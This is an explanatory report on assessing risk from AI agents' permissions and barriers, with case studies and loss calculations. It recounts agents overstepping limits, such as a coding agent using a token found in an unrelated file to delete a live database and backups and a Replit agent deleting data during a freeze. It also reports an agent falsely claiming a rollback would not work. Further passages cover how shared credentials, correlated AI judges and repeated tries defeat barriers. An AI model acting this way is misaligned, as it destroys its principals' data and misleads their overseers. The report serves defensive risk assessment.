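In November 1988, the Morris worm copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet, which then connected about 60,000 machines. GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US government's audit office, says it had infected thousands of computers by the next morning. The usual figure of 6,000 is an extrapolation from one university, and a Harvard researcher put the number between 1,000 and 3,000. The same researcher estimated the loss at $100,000 to $10 million, mostly in staff and computer time. The worm caused no lasting damage, and experts removed it from most sites within two days.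 Copying amplified the harm because each infected machine could infect others without anyone doing anything more.

The worm fits the definition of leverage less well than the other three cases because writing it took considerable skill, though releasing it took very little effort. The people at Knight, AWS and CrowdStrike were doing routine work with authorised access, which is closer to the position of a weak agent.

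### What the accidents have in common

Four conditions recur, though not every accident had all of them to the same degree.

| | Concentrated stored hazard | Speed | Wide reach | Delay or undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Knight Capital** | One system could commit the firm's capital | Millions of orders in 45 minutes | 154 stocks | Nothing stopped the orders automatically |
| **Amazon S3** | Every storage request in the region needed the same servers | The tool removed servers faster than was safe | Thousands of websites and apps | Possible, but only by a restart that took hours |
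| **CrowdStrike** | The software ran in the core of each computer | Out for 78 minutes | 8.5 million devices | No stages, and withdrawing the file did not end the outage |
| **Morris worm** | Low, since the machines had many owners | Thousands of computers overnight | Most major US research centres | No delay, but experts removed it from most sites within two days |

How much speed matters depends on how fast people can respond. Knight's senior staff saw the unwanted shares piling up as soon as the market opened, but they needed 45 minutes to stop the orders. If the orders had gone out at a tenth of the speed, Knight would have lost about $46 million in that time. A delay before an action takes effect also helps, because it gives people more time to respond.

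Some of these conditions exist because they are useful. CrowdStrike's customers want protection against new attacks within hours, and a broker that trades slowly loses business. If an assessor finds a fast, far-reaching action in an inventory, it merits examination but may turn out to be worth the risk.

### Testing the inference

Accidents like these become famous because they went badly, so the fact that they share four conditions proves little. The same conditions might be just as common in systems that have never had an accident. Checking this would require looking at occasions when people took the same small actions and no accident followed.

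The official accounts include cases where the same kind of action did no harm. AWS had routinely removed servers since it launched S3. CrowdStrike had already sent out several files of the same type without trouble, and SC Media reports that the company issues such updates several times a day. Each of those updates was also fast and far-reaching. These conditions are therefore a poor guide to how often accidents happen, because people usually work under them without causing harm.

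They may still be a good guide to how bad an accident will be. An earlier error at Knight offers a partial comparison. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate live price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight was trading automatically then as well, but the loss was about a sixtieth of the later one. The SEC's order doesn't explain the difference, so the earlier error shows only that a mistake in a fast trading system can also lead to a much smaller loss.

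A calculation from the Knight case gives stronger support because it doesn't depend on how the cases were selected. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them, and it lost roughly 7% of that. If its $2 million limit had stopped the orders at once, the same mistake by the technician would have led to a loss of about $140,000 at the same rate. The calculation assumes that the limit would have worked.

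A proper test would compare many similar mistakes in systems with and without the four conditions. Nobody seems to have the data, because a mistake that a limit catches at once rarely leads to a public report. AWS says it designs its systems to lose significant capacity with little or no effect on customers. This suggests that it has had many such incidents, but it doesn't count them.

The staff at Knight, AWS and CrowdStrike also made honest mistakes, whereas a misaligned agent might take the same actions deliberately. Years of safe operation by people are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would take them. The incidents are better evidence of how severe the harm would be. The AWS tool, for example, removed whatever servers the input specified, and would have done the same for an agent.

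In the repair firm's inventory, permission to delete invoices meets more of the four conditions than any other permission. All the invoices are in one service, a program can delete them faster than the manager can react, and the firm's tax return depends on them. The manager should ask the supplier whether the accounting service keeps deleted invoices, and for how long, because that determines whether the deletion can be undone. If the service keeps them for 30 days, the firm can restore them exactly within that period.

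## Checking which barriers would hold

The most dangerous permission the repair firm has given its assistant is to delete invoices, but several barriers might prevent the loss. The assistant's instructions may forbid it, the host program may ask a person to approve it, and the accounting service may keep deleted invoices for 30 days. An assessor has to determine how many of these barriers would still work if the assistant tried to delete all the invoices, which is often fewer than the firm has listed.

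### Layers and their holes

The psychologist James Reason developed the Swiss cheese model, in which harm gets through only when the holes in successive barriers line up. According to *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations*, Reason divided the holes into active failures, which are errors or violations by front-line workers, and latent failures, such as poor management decisions and flawed designs. When an agent erases a database, the erasure is the active failure, and the latent failure may be someone's decision a year earlier to give the agent's account more permissions than it needed.

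The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests protecting against AI risks with several independent, overlapping layers, so that if one fails, the others still work. It compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of layering depends on independence. If ten protections each fail one time in ten, they would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are unrelated, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide.

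*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in Reason's model as opening and closing at random. That fits a hospital reasonably well, where a tired nurse may happen to pick up a badly labelled bottle. It fits AI agents less well, partly because an agent that finds one route closed may look for another. Barriers in a computer system also tend to share parts, such as a password or a server, and a fault in a shared part opens a hole in every barrier that depends on it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, two smoke alarms on the same electrical circuit both stop working if the circuit fails.

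### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database along with its backups, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The founder, Crane, gives an account of the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

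The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system where mistakes are not supposed to affect customers. When it found that a credential did not match, it chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. It needed a token to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the data in nine seconds.

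The agent found a token in a file and sent one request, without having to break through any security control. A much weaker model could have done the same, though Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model on the market.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The two accounts agree on what the agent did but differ on how some of the barriers worked.

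### Why each barrier failed

Cursor's built-in rules and PocketOS's project rules were meant to stop the agent from doing anything destructive unless someone asked for it. They failed because nothing enforced them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted one of the rules and wrote that it had broken it. Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," which is true of any agent. The rule was also too narrow. As the agent quoted it, the rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A sensible employee would have understood the rule's purpose anyway, but any list of forbidden commands will leave some out.

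The separation between staging and live systems should have confined the damage to staging. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The separation covered the environment where the agent was working but not the token, which also worked on the live systems.

PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. Crane says that Railway's tokens all give full authority and that nothing on the screen warned of this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, one project or even one environment, but accepts that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Abdelwahab is probably the better source on whether narrower tokens exist. But these tokens limit where someone can act more than what they can do there. If PocketOS needed to manage the domains of its live service, even a token limited to the live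 project might have been able to delete the live database.

Railway also had a confirmation step, but only on its dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems by hand. The agent used the API, the interface for programs, which immediately carried out any request with a valid token. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on this. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to a person.

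The Daily WTF, a site about software blunders, puts more of the blame on PocketOS. It points out that connected tools like Railway's require a person's approval before every action until the user exempts them, which people do. This is a fair criticism of how many companies use agents, but Crane doesn't say how PocketOS had set its approvals. The agent also bypassed Railway's connector and sent its request straight from the developer's computer, so an approval step would have helped only if it covered every command the agent ran there.

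Backups should survive the loss of the original. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the same volume, and its documentation said that wiping the volume would delete them. The newest backup that PocketOS could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab writes instead that the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but on either account PocketOS couldn't use them that weekend.

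The last barrier was the customer's chance to undo the deletion. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted from the dashboard, but deletions through the API took effect immediately.

### How one token got past several barriers

An assessor who only counted PocketOS's barriers would have greatly overestimated its protection. It appeared to have six, but a single token got past three of them. The token worked on live systems as well as test ones, and it gave access to a route without the dashboard's confirmation step or 48-hour delay. The ordinary backups were also vulnerable because they were stored in the same place as the data.

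Keeping backups in the same place as the data is also a problem outside Railway. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists a case at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, where a Claude Code agent reportedly deleted the database and its snapshots together.

Railway also kept "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, in case of hardware failure or a natural disaster. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy the company used to restore PocketOS's database. If it was one of these, a barrier built for other causes of data loss also worked here. Baker and Haddon made the same point about guardrails, which can stop a car regardless of why it left the road.

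The recovery took days. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Crane's original post therefore overstates the permanent loss when it describes three months of reservations as gone.

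Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and now also delays the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab writes that the same thing can't happen again, which seems right for instant deletion, but the delay only helps customers who notice within two days. It also doesn't limit what the tokens can do, though Railway has promised to make each token's level of access clearer.

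### Whether the agent was misaligned

The agent's explanation suggests that the deletion was partly a mistake. It believed that the volume belonged to staging and might have stopped if it had known otherwise. But a correct label would not have stopped it from using a token it had found in an unrelated file, or from deleting storage that nobody had asked it to delete. PocketOS did not want it to work that way even on a test system, so the agent was also misaligned in the sense used here, though there is no sign that it meant to harm the company. The narrow wording of the rule suggests that poor instructions also contributed.

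All of this relies heavily on what the agent wrote afterwards, which Crane calls a confession. A language model can give a plausible explanation of an action whether or not the explanation is true. What the agent wrote is good evidence that it could recognise the rule as relevant, but weak evidence of why it broke the rule.

Whichever explanation is right, a token without permission to delete the live database would have prevented the loss. The agent's motives matter more when an assessor is judging whether a barrier would hold next time. A merely mistaken agent might never come across the token, but this one ran into an obstacle and went looking for a way around it, so random holes are a poor model of what happened.

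### Replit and the rollback that worked

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software company community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

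The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to complaints about the freeze by promising a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. As at PocketOS, an agent doing test work could also reach live data. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database while working in development, and Replit began to separate development and live databases automatically.

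Unlike PocketOS, Lemkin could undo the damage without waiting for anyone, because Replit had a working rollback feature that returned a project to an earlier state. But the agent told Lemkin that the rollback would not work, and at first he believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature and said that it covered database changes. Lemkin almost gave up on a working barrier because he relied on the agent that had done the damage for information about it.

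If the freeze was as clear as Lemkin reported, the agent acted against a known wish and was misaligned. Its claim about the rollback may have been a mistake, or it may have made the claim up. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts, so outsiders can't rule out confusing or contradictory instructions. It also calls the database part of a "pet project" built to test Replit, which would make the loss smaller than "production database" suggests. These doubts don't affect the case for separating test data from live data, which Replit did without settling them.

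### A television series with no usable backup

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about five weeks before its premiere. The newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server, and that the agent had deleted the whole project. According to that report, as summarised in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about an AI.

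TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake and that no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, blamed a failed backup. Euronews left the question open in its headline, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), while Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, reported the AI version as fact under a subheading that gave TV4's version.

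The evidence doesn't show who deleted the edit. Aftonbladet's sources said an agent did it, and TV4 was investigating a loss in its own production. It would be a mistake to cite the case as an example of a misaligned agent, or even to count it as an AI incident without noting this uncertainty.

The incident is still useful for judging barriers, because in both versions someone or something with permission to delete the edit did so, and there was no second copy to restore. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from 22 November into 2027. A working backup would have kept the premiere on schedule whether a careless editor or an AI agent deleted the edit.

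### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

People disagree about what to call the cause of a December 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter, reports that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, fix a problem without supervision. The agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working in, and a service that shows customers what they are spending was interrupted for 13 hours.

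In a published reply, Amazon blamed the outage on "misconfigured access controls". It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, no customers contacted it about the outage, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

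The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Amazon employees told the newspaper that another of the company's AI tools had caused an earlier disruption. Amazon replied that the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. But in earlier comments to the newspaper, it had attributed both incidents to user error and said that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. So there probably was a second incident, but AWS's customers may not have been able to notice it.

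The accounts of the barriers are consistent. Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. Changes like these normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers did not ask for it. A two-person rule protects against one person's bad judgement, but here the agent could act with one engineer's access. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

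Amazon has published no comparison of how often agents and engineers with equal access choose to delete a whole environment. Without one, it can't support its claim that the agent's involvement was a "coincidence", although it is right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage. The agent was misaligned with what Amazon wanted if it knew what deletion would do and preferred it as the quickest repair, but mistaken if it expected no interruption. Peer review could have caught the plan in either case, provided that the reviewer understood it.

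### When one AI checks another

Companies can add a barrier by having a second AI model judge each action before it runs. This layer seems independent because the judge is a separate program and may come from a different supplier. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, examined how independent such judges are by testing four of them, along with a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, on 1,119 sample actions. People or AI models had written and labelled the actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block.

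In one pair of AI judges, each missed about 59 of the 560 dangerous actions. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed about six of the same actions, but they both missed 29. The fixed rules missed slightly more actions than either judge, but only seven of those were also missed by one of the judges, which is close to the number expected by chance. For a company that already has an AI judge, a crude rule may therefore add more protection than a second judge.

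Yang could not establish why the judges' mistakes overlap. The judges may share blind spots from similar training, or some actions may be hard for any judge to recognise. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a related result from Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would by chance. Buying the judge from another supplier probably helps, but less than it would if different models' mistakes were independent.

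A barrier's own success rate can also mislead. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule set's misses fell by a fifth, but the extra rules caught nothing that the original rules combined with any three of the judges had missed, so the combined system did not improve.

An assessor should expect fixed rules to work less well against a misaligned agent than they did in these tests. In one collection that the rules had not been written to cover, they missed more than half of the dangerous actions. The actions were also fixed in advance, so no agent was trying to find wording that the rules would miss. One judge responded to 47 of the 560 dangerous actions by asking for human review, which stops nothing if the company has nobody to do it.

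### Three checks for an assessor

The cases suggest three checks for every barrier on an assessor's list. The first is whether the barrier still works if the agent ignores its instructions. Replit's freeze and Cursor's rules both fail this check, and so does an approval step that the agent is only told to use. Instructions are still worth writing because they make bad actions less likely, but an assessor should not count them as barriers that would hold.

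Another question is whether the barrier shares a credential or a location with another barrier or with the hazard itself. You can find out by asking what single thing could disable each barrier. At PocketOS, the same token could have disabled several. The shared part can also be a person, as when the engineer who starts an agent is the only one who approves its work, or an AI model, as with Yang's judges.

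The remaining check is whether anyone has tested the barrier by the route and with the credential that the agent would use. If PocketOS had deleted a spare volume from Railway's dashboard, it would have seen a confirmation step and a 48-hour delay and felt reassured. The same test through the API, with the token from the file, would have shown that neither applied. A test can also show that a safeguard works. If Lemkin had used the rollback once, he would not have believed the agent's claim that it wouldn't work.

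The repair firm's manager can run the checks in an afternoon. Suppose the firm also saves a weekly copy of its invoices to the company drive, and the assistant still has all the access listed in its inventory.

| Barrier | If the assistant ignores its instructions | What it shares | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instruction never to delete invoices** | Fails | The AI model whose behaviour is in doubt | Not worth counting, even if the assistant obeys in a trial |
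| **Manager's approval in the host program** | Holds for the accounting tool | The manager's logins, which also work in the assistant's browser | Try to delete a dummy invoice by both routes |
| **Deleted invoices kept for 30 days** | Holds, unless the assistant can also empty the bin | The key that can delete the invoices | Delete a dummy invoice with that key, then restore it |
| **Weekly copy on the company drive** | Fails, because the assistant can change every file there | The manager's account, as with the browser | Restore the copy, then check whether the assistant's account can alter it |

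The firm nominally has four barriers. Through the manager's account, the assistant could bypass the approval step and overwrite the weekly copy, so these two could fail together. That leaves the supplier's 30-day bin, which nobody at the firm has ever used. Until the manager has restored a dummy invoice from it, any estimate of the possible loss should assume that deleted invoices cannot be recovered.

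## Estimating the likely and the worst loss

The repair firm's manager now knows which of the assistant's permissions is the most dangerous and which barriers might hold, but needs two figures to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The likely loss is the average of the possible losses, weighted by how often each would happen. The worst loss is the most the assistant could cost the firm through its access, however rarely. For the same permission, the worst loss can be a thousand times the likely loss.

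### Scoring what the agent controls

Williams and Yampolskiy start with targets, the things an AI's output can affect. In a chemical plant, for example, a controller sends a signal that opens a valve, which changes a flow and then a reaction downstream. Each of these is a possible target, and an assessor who considers only one may miss the effects on the others. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore advise choosing targets at very different scales and scoring each one.

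For each target, the assessor estimates the maximum damage by imagining that a hostile person has taken over the AI component and is trying to do as much harm as they can. Williams and Yampolskiy use a person instead of the true worst case because the true worst case would be absurdly unlikely or would require a superhuman AI. They treat the result as an upper limit and expect almost every real accident to do much less harm.

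The assessor then scores four features of the system around the AI:

- **Coupling** is how many connections the AI has to other parts of the system, and how strong they are. It can be low, medium or high.
- **Complexity of interaction** is how hard it is to predict what those connections will do. Linear interactions are predictable after a few observations, while complex ones can change suddenly.
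- **Energy level** is low for household appliances and computers, medium for transport and mining, and high for nuclear power and space travel.
- **Knowledge gap** is the difference between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it.

Coupling and complexity together determine the risk of a system accident, which arises from interactions that the operators don't understand.

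| | Linear | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High coupling** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium coupling** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low coupling** | Low | Low | Medium |

A similar grid converts energy level and knowledge gap into a letter for the amount of damage and a number for how far the victims are from the system. The number is 1 for operators, 2 for other staff and users, 3 for bystanders and 4 for future generations. A low-energy system with a small or medium knowledge gap scores L2, and a high-energy system with a large gap scores C4, where C means catastrophic. The assessor lists these results beside the maximum damage without merging them into one number.

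With invented damage figures, three of the billing assistant's targets might score as follows.

| Target | Maximum damage | Coupling and complexity | System accident risk | Energy and knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invoices** | $2,000,000 | High, linear | Medium | L2 |
| **Outgoing mail** | $300,000 | Medium, moderate | Medium | L2 |
| **Refunds** | $60,000 | Low, linear | Low | L2 |

The last column doesn't help here, because all three targets run on computers and so count as low-energy. The same problem appears in one of Williams and Yampolskiy's examples, the fictional spaceship computer HAL 9000. They put the maximum damage from its control of life support at over $10 billion and four lives, but it still scores only L2 on the grid. If the manager decided that AI agents have a large knowledge gap, the invoices would score M4, which implies harm to future generations. For an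 office agent, the maximum damage is much more informative than the energy score.

These scores indicate which targets need protection, but they are not probabilities. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend ordinary non-AI safeguards and human oversight for any target with high damage potential, even if the AI is simple. Their example is robotic welding equipment, which has several layers of protection because of the harm it could do, although its control system is not complex.

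### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues place possible losses on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a loss affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, including any further actions by the AI and any process it has already started. Persistence doesn't include how hard the damage is to repair, so an agent that erases an archive in nine seconds and then stops has caused a loss of low persistence, even if nobody ever recovers the records.

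They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. They used the cost as a stand-in for both axes and converted it to a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The scores fall into three classes.

| Class | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| **Deviation** | Some harm, fairly easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion, a score of 62 |
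| **Bounded loss of control** | Great damage, hard but possible to contain | From there up to an existential catastrophe |
| **Strict loss of control** | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | The top of the scale |

The lower boundary is the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. The Replit deletion falls below it, so Stix and colleagues class it as a deviation. Of the 12 scenarios, eight are bounded and four are strict, and the least expensive of them would cost about $30 billion.

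Their graph uses the same dollar figure for both axes, so it can't show a loss that is severe but brief. The logarithm also makes differences that matter to a small firm look minor. A $2 million loss scores 43 and a $40,000 loss scores 31, but the repair firm would survive only the smaller one. The manager can keep the two axes and set boundaries that suit the firm, for example by separating losses it could pay from savings, losses it would have to borrow to cover, and losses that would close it.

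### The billing assistant in numbers

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying three terms, and the manager can do the same:

expected loss = how often a harmful sequence starts × the chance that it runs to the end × the harm if it does

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant makes ten requests a year that would delete every invoice. Each request must pass two barriers, the manager's approval and a rule in the accounting service that refuses bulk deletions. Each barrier fails 1% of the time. If both fail, the firm loses its invoices for good and closes, which costs its owners, staff and creditors $2 million. The manager's earlier estimate of this loss was $150,000 because it covered only the bills that customers would never pay.

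If the barriers fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same request is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The expected loss is 10 × 0.0001 × $2 million, which is $2,000 a year.

But the barriers may share a weakness. For example, the manager's saved login might let the assistant approve its own request and also switch off the bulk-deletion rule. Reliability engineers have a simple formula for such common-cause failures:

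chance that both fail = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

Here q is the failure rate of each barrier, and β (beta) is the share of those failures that have a common cause and so defeat both barriers at once. The first term covers the shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With q at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the chance that both barriers fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.00108. The expected loss rises to about $21,600 a year, nearly eleven times the earlier figure, although neither barrier has become less reliable.

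Now suppose the manager has tested the accounting service's 30-day bin and found that it works. The firm then has 30 days to undo a deletion, so a successful request costs it only the $40,000 needed to restore the invoices and chase late payments. The expected loss falls to about $430.

| Case | Chance that both barriers fail | Loss if they do | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent barriers** | 0.0001 | $2,000,000 | $2,000 |
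| **A tenth of failures shared** | 0.00108 | $2,000,000 | $21,600 |
| **A tenth shared, deletion delayed** | 0.00108 | $40,000 | $430 |

The expected loss depends heavily on β. Without delayed deletion, it is about $4,000 if 1% of failures are shared and about $100,000 if half are. Removing the shared weakness would reduce the expected loss about as much as making both barriers ten times more reliable.

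β is also the hardest input to measure. The manager could estimate a 1% failure rate from several hundred trials, but the barriers fail together only about once in a thousand requests, so estimating β would take many thousands of trials. It is easier to look for logins and other parts that the barriers share.

The number of harmful requests is uncertain too. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes how developers can forecast rare failures that never appeared in testing. They score each test by how close it came to a failure, then extrapolate from the highest scores to the much larger number of cases the system will handle in use. The forecast tends to be too low if real work contains a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. For the repair firm, such an input might be a customer's email that happens to read like an instruction to clear the accounts.

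### Why a misaligned agent breaks the average

The calculation treats harmful requests as accidents that occur ten times a year, whether or not the barriers block them. That is reasonable for an agent that sometimes misreads an instruction, but a misaligned agent that is still trying to delete the invoices after a refusal may make another request.

If each try has a chance p of getting past both barriers, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

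1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.00108 and n at 1,000, the firm has about a 66% chance of losing its invoices, even though the barriers are as good as before. If the barriers shared no weakness, the chance would still be nearly 10%. At one request a minute, 1,000 tries would take less than 17 hours.

A manager who saw dozens of refused deletions would presumably step in, so the agent could make 1,000 tries only if nobody was reading the refusals. The tries may also not be independent. If a fixed rule blocks the deletions, repeating the same request will get the same refusal every time, and the 66% estimate would be too high.

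However, an agent that varies its requests can learn from the ones that fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of attackers sending fraudulent emails, whose first 100 failures shape the 101st attempt. A risk model that treats every attempt alike will therefore underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

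The agent may also keep its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) examines tasks with k steps, each of which succeeds with a small probability p, and an agent that can make B single-step attempts in total. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ. If it keeps each step it has completed, the chance is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With two steps, a 1% chance of success at each, and 20 attempts, the agent's chance of finishing is 0.2% in the first case and 2% in the second. The higher figure may apply to an assistant that finds a manager's password, because it still has the password if a later step fails.

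### When to judge by the worst case

The firm could not budget for the expected loss of $21,600 a year as a regular cost, because in about 99 years out of 100 it would lose nothing to the assistant, and in the other it would lose $2 million and close. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the average does not describe what matters when rare losses are very large. It notes that nuclear regulators require several layers of defence and an explicit analysis of what is uncertain, rather than judging safety by expected outcomes.

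Averages are more useful to someone who bears the same risk many times. An insurer covering thousands of similar firms could base a premium on the $21,600, if it trusted the inputs. A supplier that sold the same assistant to 100,000 such firms could expect more than a thousand of them to close every year, so a risk that looks small to each customer can be unacceptable for the supplier. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) similarly notes that with a billion people running agents, even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times.

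The repair firm should judge by maximum damage whenever a single loss would put it out of business. It should also use maximum damage for smaller losses if the assistant could keep trying unnoticed or if nobody has tested the barriers, because the average would then depend on a guess. For low-stakes errors, such as a badly worded reminder, the average is good enough.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. They doubt that AI developers can offer comparable guarantees yet, because nobody designs the inner workings of a model by hand. This is less of a problem for a firm deploying an agent, because it can get its guarantees by restricting the agent's permissions instead of relying on the model.

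A serious objection to judging by the worst case is that imagined worst cases have no natural limit. Williams and Yampolskiy raise it themselves, using the example of a nuclear plant's cooling system. One assessor might say that if the system malfunctioned, the plant would lose only a day's output because a backup would take over. Another might suppose that the backup fails too and the core is lost. A third might suppose that the containment building also fails, endangering millions of people. The repair firm's manager could similarly imagine that the assistant finds a supplier's password, the supplier's systems fail, and a hospital loses its heating.

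*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The severity then seems infinite, and no probability is small enough to make the risk acceptable. The paper suggests a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means reducing a risk until the money and effort needed to go further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. By this standard the firm should certainly test its 30-day bin, which takes an afternoon, but it needn't hire a second bookkeeper to check every reminder.

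This principle helps the manager decide when to stop adding protection, but not how much damage to write down. For a weak agent, the manager can reasonably base the worst case on the inventory, by imagining a hostile person who has the assistant's tools and any password it could find, but who can't break into anything else. Some losses then have definite limits. For instance, refunds can't exceed the balance in the payment account if the service allows no overdraft. The manager can also leave out the hospital unless one of the supplier logins on the company drive controls its heating.

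The estimated maximum loss can still be too low. Williams and Yampolskiy put the maximum damage from a robot vacuum cleaner's movements at a few hundred dollars, for broken furniture or a ruined robot. They later added a footnote about a similar robot that had sucked up the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. Paramedics had to free her. The estimate had not included harm from the robot's suction. An assessor should ask people who know the work what the list has left out, and should treat the maximum as uncertain.

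### Whether anyone can put a probability on loss of control

The manager can count refused requests and test the barriers. But several papers from 2026 express doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of the much larger losses that Stix and colleagues call loss of control.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* argues that the usual calculation fails at every stage. Researchers have no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps. No catastrophic loss of control has occurred, so there is no historical rate to start from. Tests of propensity are too immature to supply the missing numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly lists detailed threat modelling and estimates of uncertainty among the main gaps in the evidence.

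Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered all of it, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which rates the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

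No study gave strong evidence that its results would hold in real use. The only two studies of autonomous replication, where an AI copies itself to other machines, gave conflicting results. Uuk and colleagues warn against taking weak evidence of risk to mean that the risk is low. A realistic test of the most dangerous properties might be too dangerous to run, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were real. Uuk and colleagues also covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026.

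Others are more optimistic about measurement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* suggests that tracking early signs, such as resistance to being shut down, can make the assessment more concrete. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go furthest in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They tested 13 models on 29 tasks and scored each one for misaligned motive, capability to do harm, and ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores into one and compared it with how the models behaved in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved the harmful objective and another AI, reading the record afterwards, did not notice.

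The overall score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. This is good evidence that the score can rank models within such simulations, but weaker evidence about real deployments, because Huang and colleagues built each scenario around the same traits that the score measures. The score is also relative, so a model that scores twice as high isn't necessarily twice as likely to cause a disaster.

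The multiplication is a more serious problem for judging weak agents. If a model has almost no capability to do harm and can't evade monitoring, its overall score will be close to zero, however bad its motives are. That makes sense for a long campaign against people who are trying to stop it, but not for a single deletion the agent already has permission to make, so a low score should not reassure the repair firm.

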